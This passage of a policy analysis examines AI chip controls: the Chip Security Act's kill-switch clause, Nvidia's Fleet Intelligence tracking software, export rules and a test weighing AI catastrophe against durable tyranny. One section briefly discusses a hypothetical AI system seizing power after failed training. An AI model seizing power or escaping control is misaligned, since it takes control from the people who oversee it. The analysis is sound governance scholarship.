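The clause appears in a list of things the Act does not do. In the June 2026 text, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms "that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing locks a device when it leaves a permitted area.

This clause prevents officials and courts from reading the Act as an order to require an off-switch, but it does not prohibit Commerce from requiring one. A short phrase such as "the Secretary may not require" would have made it a prohibition. Supporters of the bill nevertheless describe the clause as a ban. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware.

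The difference matters because of two other passages. The same list preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law, so if existing law already lets the department make an off-switch a condition of an export licence, the Act would not remove that power. Commerce must also study possible improvements to the first mechanisms, including any method the Secretary considers appropriate to prevent unauthorised use, and may later make those improvements compulsory. A determined Secretary could argue that an off-switch is such a method, and that the Act allows it without requiring it.

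That argument might well fail in court. A judge could see from the drafting history that lawmakers had removed the study of ways to modify chips, along with the open-ended foreign policy objective. The clause is therefore somewhat useful as evidence of what Congress intended. But someone who fears lasting control would want the prohibition itself, because a later Congress would then have to vote openly to remove it.

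The list has the same weakness on chips inside the United States. The Act does not direct Commerce to apply its requirements to those chips, so this scheme does not cover American newspapers or opposition parties.

### The mechanisms, the deadlines and the defence bill

An exporter could satisfy the June 2026 text without any chip reporting its location. The text's listed mechanisms include periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination, periodic attestations that all of a company's chips are accounted for, and ping-based checks with a trusted landmark server. An attestation here is a company's formal statement, not a chip's signature. An American cloud company could give one for data centres it securely controls abroad, as could other organisations that Commerce considers reliable. The July 2025 draft also allowed any other method that could show a chip's location with "significant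 confidence". Commerce would decide which mechanisms to require.

If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress a report on suitable mechanisms by late July 2027 and proposed regulations by late September. The final rule and the first requirement would be due at the end of 2027. The study of stronger mechanisms would follow a year later, and any resulting requirement might not arrive until the end of 2030. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other export powers had not dealt with foreign rivals' chips, but it would first have to consult other departments and give Congress thirty days' notice.

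Rehman, who supports a treaty to pause AI development and admits to having no legal experience, finds these deadlines far too long. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an owner might move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman wants the register of exported chips to be compulsory because the records could later help to verify a treaty. A supporter is thus already proposing to reuse an anti-smuggling record for a much larger purpose. Opponents predict this kind of expansion, but Rehman would see it as planning ahead.

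Huizenga tried to attach the Act to a larger bill in 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but it did not become law. The second attempt has more support. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export control measures aimed at China into the defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

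On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, calls this a significant endorsement of the measures that committee members want in the final defence package. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text then, so the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but not yet enacted.

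### How China, Nvidia and the industry reacted

China objected to controls built into chips before any existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether there were back doors in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that the technology for tracking and remotely disabling Nvidia's chips was already mature.

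Nvidia answered within a week, in the post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." It argued that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's control, which hackers and hostile states could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. It also rejected the comparison with phone features that let people find or erase a lost handset, arguing that these are optional software that the user controls.

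The clause on kill switches was in the draft of 15 July, two weeks before the summons, so Chinese suspicion and Nvidia's protest do not explain it. Huizenga's thanks for feedback suggest that earlier industry lobbying may have produced it. The episode shows that a proposal can hurt a company even if nobody adopts it, since Nvidia had to defend a chip against an accusation based partly on what American politicians had discussed.

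In the wider industry, the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that tracking would work, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that a mechanism built to report on a chip could give attackers a way in. Beijing also kept up its opposition, protesting against the plan to put the three measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

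For most of this period, the American chip industry's commercial interests helped keep controls narrow. Chipmakers wanted few burdens on their sales, and lawmakers gave them longer deadlines, more options and the clause on kill switches. Foreign newspapers and opposition parties had no comparable influence, but they benefited from Nvidia's as long as the company continued to resist.

### Nvidia makes its tracking tool compulsory

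In late 2026 Nvidia came under heavy pressure over smuggling. Congress was investigating its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export rules. In his opening statement, Scott raised the question of whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

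Three days before that hearing, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

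When Nvidia first described Fleet Intelligence in 2025, it called the software opt-in, said customers would install it themselves, and repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register to become official Nvidia partners. Later that month, the requirement was extended to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States.

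This is the clearest case of growth in the record. Within about a year, and without a vote in any legislature, an optional product became a condition of partnership in one region and then a general requirement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that Bloomberg saw the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The tool is still software, but those customers cannot opt out of it, so it no longer passes the test Nvidia set in August 2025.

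Nvidia extended the tool's reach, but it says the software only reads data and cannot change a machine's settings, so it cannot slow or stop a chip. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a company that does not comply, as it always could. That may be a serious threat to a growing cloud company, but it would not stop the chips already in the company's data centre.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects and who sees it

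A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent sends every GPU's serial number, the server's public and private network addresses, the time the machine last started, and the driver and firmware versions. It then reports clock speeds, temperatures, errors and memory use at regular intervals, and also monitors the links between GPUs.

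Nvidia gives an ordinary engineering reason for each item. A high temperature may explain why a job is slow, and a serial number helps with warranty claims. But these items reveal much more than a ping check does, because they show how hard each chip is working. Thousands of linked chips running near their limits for weeks would look very much like a large training run.

Lawmakers had dropped the study of workload checks from the Chip Security Act by June 2026. Five months later, Nvidia required some foreign customers to install software that collects part of the data such checks would need. The software does not read models or training data, and nothing in Nvidia's announcement suggests that Nvidia or BIS uses the collected data to infer what customers are doing. However, officials could ask for that data.

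The data goes to Nvidia's cloud service, where customers can view their own machines on a dashboard and produce reports. BIS appears to see only what a customer supplies for an audit, since the announcement does not mention a live feed. Nvidia signs each report so that an auditor can detect later changes, but it does not log the signatures publicly, so outsiders have no public record of how many reports have been produced.

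This arrangement gives the chipmaker the role CSET wanted a third party to have. Nvidia has a commercial reason to overlook a doubtful customer, but after the hearings in Congress it also has a strong reason to be strict.

The evidence is weaker for older chips. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so an H100 can report its details but cannot provide a signed check of its firmware to support them. An owner who altered the agent might be able to make an H100 appear healthy and compliant. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location partly from message delays, which are harder to fake than a network address. Smugglers can avoid this monitoring by never installing the software, although a cloud company whose registered chips stopped reporting would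 presumably have to explain why.

The service checks the firmware on newer chips every day. Petrie's plan for licensing existing chips through firmware would need such a check. Nvidia has not proposed licences, but if a government wanted them in a few years, part of the system needed to enforce them would already exist.

A control can spread without being compulsory, because some customers will accept it if it speeds up sales. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new rules another hurdle for honest customers who had already passed screening, and worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if it helped his customers get approval for chips. The Chip Security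 Act could create the same incentive, because it asks Commerce to recommend looser export limits for chips that carry security mechanisms.

### New uses for export powers in 2026

The US government expanded its reach in 2026 without any new feature in the chips. In June, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement that would give the government early access to leading AI models. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare describes the result in its title as a "de facto" licensing system.

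This is good evidence that officials will use an existing power in a new way when they are worried enough. Export law exists to control what leaves the country, but here it took an American company's products off the market. The case also shows that a restriction can end quickly. Both facts would matter if Commerce could switch off chips. A hospital could perhaps tolerate losing one AI model for nineteen days, because it could use another, but losing all its working chips for that long would be far worse.

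In November, BIS issued rules meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting advanced chips in third countries. A location check cannot detect this remote use. Martin explains that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion.

The rules also require exporters to identify a chip's remote users. This extends the purpose of the controls, which began by restricting where a chip could be located and now also cover who rents time on it. The change is reasonable if the original restriction was justified, because renting a forbidden chip defeats the rule as thoroughly as smuggling one.

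Nvidia is applying the new rules worldwide and supports legislation that would give them explicit statutory authority. That support suggests their current legal basis may be uncertain. A statute could add limits that the rules lack, but it would also make it harder for a later administration to abandon the power.

### Locks on Polish trains and Ukrainian tractors

No AI chip has a compulsory off-switch yet, so evidence about how people use such locks has to come from other machines. The closest match is a dispute about trains made by the Polish company Newag. In 2022 a regional railway sent some of its Newag trains to an independent workshop for an overhaul, and afterwards the trains would not start. The workshop hired three hackers from the group Dragon Sector, who spent months examining the trains' software.

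In a 2023 talk, *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains*, the hackers reported code that disabled a train if it stood still for too many days or if satellite positioning placed it at one of several workshops owned by Newag's competitors. They also found an undocumented sequence of cab controls that unlocked the train. Newag denies putting any such function in its trains. It blamed a smear campaign by competitors, raised the possibility that hackers had interfered with the software, and later sued the workshop and the hackers.

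If the hackers are right, Newag combined a location check with an off-switch to win repair contracts. The Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require that combination. The customer had bought the trains outright, had not agreed to any such lock and learned of it only because the workshop paid for months of investigation. The firmware of an AI chip would probably be much harder for an outsider to examine, since Nvidia's chips run only code that Nvidia has signed. The case therefore supports the argument for published designs and independent audits. It is weaker evidence that public rules expand, because no public rule authorised this lock.

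The Ukrainian case shows a lock working as its makers might have hoped. After Russian troops occupied Melitopol in 2022, they took nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer and sent some of it more than a thousand kilometres to Chechnya. A local businessman told CNN that the thieves could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The dealer could also track the machines by GPS. The businessman said the thieves seemed to have found people in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and could still sell the machines for parts.

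For supporters of chip controls, this is close to an ideal result. The owner's country had lost control of the territory, no police could reach the thieves, and the lock still denied them most of what they had stolen. But Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against software locks, argues in *About Those Kill-Switched Ukrainian Tractors* (2022) that a company that can disable a looted tractor in Chechnya can disable a farmer's tractor anywhere, and so can anyone able to hack the company or give it orders.

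The facts fit both readings. Melitopol shows that a remote lock can work across a border in wartime, but one case in which nearly everyone sympathises with those who used the lock is little evidence of how often people would abuse the same power. The lock partly failed, since thieves could still profit by breaking up a harvester for parts. An AI chip has few parts worth selling, so a working lock should deter chip smugglers more.

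### Powers that shrank

Narrow powers do not always grow. Lawmakers dropped Foster's start-up lock and did not restore it in later drafts. They then dropped the study of ways to modify smuggled chips, and later made the reporting of suspicious chips optional. The 2023 executive order that required developers to report very large training runs is no longer in force. The voluntary Clipper chip failed for lack of customers. Commerce allowed Anthropic's models to return within three weeks.

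These cases show that controls do not always expand, but the reasons they contract are less reassuring. Nvidia and other chipmakers had a motive to resist the Chip Security Act and the access to lawmakers they needed to do so. When Nvidia itself decided to expand a control, as it did with Fleet Intelligence, its foreign cloud customers had no say in the decision and few alternative suppliers.

The record is also biased. Journalists and campaigners write about locks that strand trains, while locks that do only what their makers promised get little attention, so counting famous cases would overstate how often controls expand. But the record omits controls that the people using them keep secret, and the locks on the Polish trains might have stayed secret too.

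The strongest evidence that limited controls expand comes from monitoring. In about a year, Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for a class of foreign customers, and it collects more than a location check needs. Export rules also expanded from the sale of chips to their remote use. Nobody has yet turned a location check on AI chips into an off-switch, which is the step opponents fear most.

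That absence may reflect how little time has passed more than any stable limit. The Chip Security Act would not require its first mechanisms until about the end of 2027, and Commerce would not have to report on stronger ones until a year later. The smuggling scandal led Nvidia to do in November 2026 what it had still resisted that spring. A more serious event, such as an attack planned with smuggled chips, might create a demand for off-switches that the present clause would do little to stop.

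## How the verdict on each mechanism depends on the standard of success

Two people who agree about the record so far may still disagree about what to build next because they differ over how likely each kind of disaster is or how bad it would be. A simple test separates these two questions.

### The test

A control is worth having if the fall in the chance of uncontrolled development, times how bad that would be, exceeds the rise in the chance of durable control, times how bad that would be. Writing U for a catastrophe that uncontrolled development causes and D for durable control:

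fall in U × badness of U > rise in D × badness of D

We don't need to know how bad each outcome is, only how many times as bad D is as U. The control passes if that number is below the break-even figure, which is the fall in the probability of U divided by the rise in the probability of D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control cuts the chance of U from 10% to 7% and raises the chance of D from 2% to 3%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the control passes, because the 3-point cut in U outweighs the 1-point rise in D. If D (durable control) is four times as bad as U, the control fails, because the rise in D then counts as 4 points. It breaks even when D is three times as bad.

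The test leaves out ordinary costs, such as slower medical research or data centres that stop by mistake, which count against a control under either standard. It can also mislead when applied to a whole package. Suppose the package above consists of location checks, inspections and an off-switch, and the checks and inspections alone would deliver two of the three points of protection without raising D. The off-switch then adds one point of protection for one point of danger, so it fails the test for anyone who thinks durable control is even slightly worse.

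### How likely each outcome is

Most published estimates give the size of a risk, but the test depends on how much a control would change that risk. The size still matters because a control cannot remove more risk than exists.

In a 2023 survey reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The median estimate was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%.

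Suppose a mechanism removes a fifth of this risk and adds one percentage point to the chance of durable control. For a researcher with the median risk estimate, U would fall by one point, so the mechanism would be acceptable only if durable control were the less bad outcome. At the mean estimate, U would fall by 3.2 points, and the mechanism would be acceptable unless durable control were more than about three times as bad. At 70%, U would fall by 14 points. At 0%, it would not fall at all, and nothing could justify the mechanism. Researchers with the same values could therefore reach opposite verdicts because their risk estimates differ.

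Kauk also asked 241 language models the question, and their median answer was 10%. Their answers were much closer together, but Kauk thinks they probably reflect published surveys and developers' training choices, so they add little evidence.

Some well-known estimates may include both outcomes. Scher and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of catastrophe, and a 10% to 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". A lasting tyranny would fit that description too. Anyone who uses such a figure for U alone has probably counted part of D as U.

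The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked a more precise question, about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

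On those figures, nine-tenths of the risk under rapid progress comes after 2030. This helps the case for slow hardware projects. Ansari does not expect chips with the strongest controls to be common before about 2032, but they would still arrive in time for most of the danger. However, the forecasts also cover catastrophes that chip controls might do little to prevent, such as an accident with military AI.

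Estimates of the chance of lasting control are scarcer. 80,000 Hours multiplies three rough guesses for the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries to establish it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. This gives about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance over a thousand years would be about 3%, compared with Caplan's estimate of 5% for the same period.

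Chip controls could add nearly a whole point to the 0.3% risk. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of success at only 5%, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, and a key holder who could stop the resisters' chips would weaken that resistance. If chip controls raised the chance of success to 20%, the total risk would rise to about 1.25%. A later 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*, covers a wider range of ways a few people could use AI to take power, and ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

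None of these figures is based on a measured frequency, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The test is more useful for showing which guess a person's verdict depends on than for settling the matter.

### How bad each outcome would be

80,000 Hours considers a permanent totalitarian regime at least as bad as extinction, because millions or billions of people would live in terrible conditions with very little hope of recovery. Totalitarian regimes killed perhaps more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, though none came close to ruling the world.

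In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a person who seized the world would be worse than an AI system that did. People who want to rule the world are likely to be unusually callous, and they can be vengeful or sadistic, while developers spend a great deal of effort training AI systems to be kind and honest.

Davidson also gives reasons to doubt this. The training of an AI system that seized power would have failed in at least one important way, so the average chatbot is a poor guide to how it would behave. Future systems may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting results, which could leave them with goals that people would find worthless. A dictator who felt completely secure might have less reason to hurt anyone. The comparison also leaves out other dangers of uncontrolled development, such as terrorists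 using a model to design a pathogen.

The comparison between catastrophe and permanent tyranny depends on how many people the catastrophe kills. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could rebuild, and many people would think permanent tyranny several times worse. Extinction leaves nobody to rebuild, so extinction and permanent tyranny seem much closer in how bad they are. There is also some chance of escaping a tyranny that looks permanent. If half of such regimes eventually fell, they would on average be less bad than a truly permanent one.

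### Surveillance as protection

The best-known philosophical argument for accepting more control in exchange for safety is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

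Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret or eliminate the materials. Some people would use it, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened, and many cities would be destroyed. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom attributes that difficulty to luck.

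Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless two things change. States must become able to stop almost any small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, and some form of global governance must make states cooperate when the stakes are highest. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

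In the most extreme version of the remedy, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software watches the recordings for signs of an attack. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He offers the system as an illustration and gives no overall verdict, because it could also protect a despot from rebellion. He argues only that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to how likely the hypothesis is.

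Chip controls look fairly attractive by comparison. Like a plutonium bomb, the largest training runs need something scarce, in this case chips that few companies can make, so a government that watches the chips has less need to watch people. This advantage shrinks as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. If an ordinary computer were ever enough, AI would be like a bomb made of glass and a battery, and chip controls would have to cover everyone's machines to offer any protection.

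Bostrom's argument supports only a narrow power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. It would justify stopping a developer whose own engineers say they cannot control their model, but not pressuring an ally over a trade treaty. The argument places far fewer limits on who holds the power. Bostrom notes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, one superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone else would in theory be satisfactory. Someone who accepts the argument therefore still has to consider the risk of lasting control when choosing who holds the keys.

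### Five mechanisms under the two standards

The table shows the verdict on five mechanisms under each standard separately, and the condition that would reverse each verdict. The last row covers a mechanism that can stop any chosen chip immediately on order.

| Mechanism | Effect on uncontrolled development | Reverses if | Effect on durable control | Reverses if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location checks | Helps a little | Reckless developers rent chips remotely or use chips outside the scheme | Nearly harmless | One office keeps the records for years, or a failed check locks the chip |
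| Metering with reports | Helps if nearly every chip reports | Dangerous models need too few chips to stand out | Tolerable if reports give only a yes or no | Reports name users and go to a single government or firm |
| Licence signed by one government | Helps a lot, even abroad | That government's own developers are the reckless ones | Harmful | Buyers can easily switch to chips it does not license |
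| All-or-nothing licence signed by rivals | Helps in a general emergency | The rivals fear the cost of a halt too much to order one | Mostly safe | One rival has a secret stock of unlicensed chips |
| Selective off-switch | Helps most | Owners can disconnect their chips, or a thief gets the key | Most harmful | Every order needs independent holders in several countries |

Location checks are the hardest mechanism to reject. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they lower U by 0.5 points and raise D by 0.02 points. They would then pass unless durable control were more than 25 times as bad as the outcome U measures. The usual objection is that they will grow into stronger controls.

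Many arguments about location checks are about the chance that an off-switch will follow, and the test can include that chance. If the off-switch would add one point of protection and one point of danger, a 5% chance of it changes the figures to a fall of 0.55 points and a rise of 0.07, and lowers the break-even figure from 25 to about 8. For someone who thinks durable control is four times worse, location checks stop being worthwhile once the chance of an off-switch passes 14%.

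The verdict on metering depends more on design details than the verdict on any other mechanism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls computation an indirect proxy for risk, and a meter protects people less when computation tracks risk poorly. The harm from metering depends on what the chip reports and to whom.

A licence signed by one government slows everyone except the signer. That is a great advantage if the most reckless developers are abroad. If they are at home, the licence restrains the wrong developers, and the signing government may feel safe enough to let its own hurry.

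The all-or-nothing licence that Buterin proposes in *d/acc* does reasonably well by both standards because it cannot be used to single anyone out. For the same reason, it suits people who fear a general race to superintelligence better than those who fear one careless laboratory or a terrorist group.

### Verdicts that do not reverse

A mechanism that makes lasting control more likely without making a safety failure less likely fails however the two outcomes are weighed. An off-switch in a data centre whose government would cut the power anyway comes close to this, because the switch adds little safety.

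Other measures lower both risks, so they pass however the two are weighted. Examples are chip records that a parliament and several foreign governments can see, and public logs of signatures.

Requiring three of five holders to approve can also help on both counts if the holders are independent. However, this makes it harder to force a shutdown by refusing approval, which some people who fear uncontrolled development would consider a drawback.

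### Whose control people fear

People estimate the rise in the chance of durable control differently because they fear different rulers. An American official who mainly fears that China's government will dominate the world may think that American licences on exported chips lower both risks, in which case the licences pass the test however the two risks are weighted. A Chinese official who fears American domination would count the same licences as a large rise in D. Both may be applying the test correctly to the ruler they fear.

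The verdict also depends on whom one fears most within a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats both company leaders and heads of state as possible plotters. Someone who worries most about a company's chief executive should want the government to be able to stop that company's chips, while someone who worries most about the president should want to keep that power from the government, and might prefer that chipmakers or foreign parties hold the keys.

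Citizens and foreigners also face different risks from a government that holds the keys, because only citizens can vote it out. The order of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models suspended access for foreign nationals, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

How bad durable control would be also depends on who holds it. A chipmaker that wants to overcharge its customers forever is much less bad than a dictator who wants revenge. If a company held the keys, durable control might be more likely but less bad, at least until a government took over the company.

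### Controls that outlast the government that installs them

A government that installs a chip control also hands it to its successors. If the United States began a licensing scheme in 2030, any winner of the 2032, 2036 or 2040 presidential election could use it for purposes its designers had rejected.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies, which include the United States, will have become authoritarian. If each of the eight is equally likely to be among the two, the chance for the United States is about 6%. Adding futures in which only one democracy becomes authoritarian makes it higher. An authoritarian government would not necessarily be permanent, but it would be bad for one to inherit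 a working off-switch.

How long a control lasts therefore matters as much as how strong it is. Suppose a control lowers U by three points as soon as it starts and raises D by 0.1 points for every year it stays in the chips. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the control does more good than harm for up to thirty years. If durable control is four times as bad, the limit is seven and a half years. A licence requirement with these effects that expired after five years would do more good than harm by either standard.

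Waiting until the danger is obvious would avoid some of this risk, but Bostrom replies that surveillance systems take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He adds that several decades of effort during the Cold War brought only limited disarmament, even though everybody accepted that nuclear war was a real danger. Chips with strong controls would also take years to arrive.

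Bostrom considers building such a system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to use it that way, and suggests that the system should need several independent parties' permission to operate. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the danger of tyranny by preventing a cruder one from being built in a panic.

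That is a serious argument for settling the keys, logs and expiry dates early, but a weaker one for installing an off-switch early, because in a panic a government could take over the system and drop its safeguards. *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that others put in place. Safeguards in the chip itself, such as a requirement for a foreign holder's signature, are harder for a later government to remove than those that depend on courts or laws.
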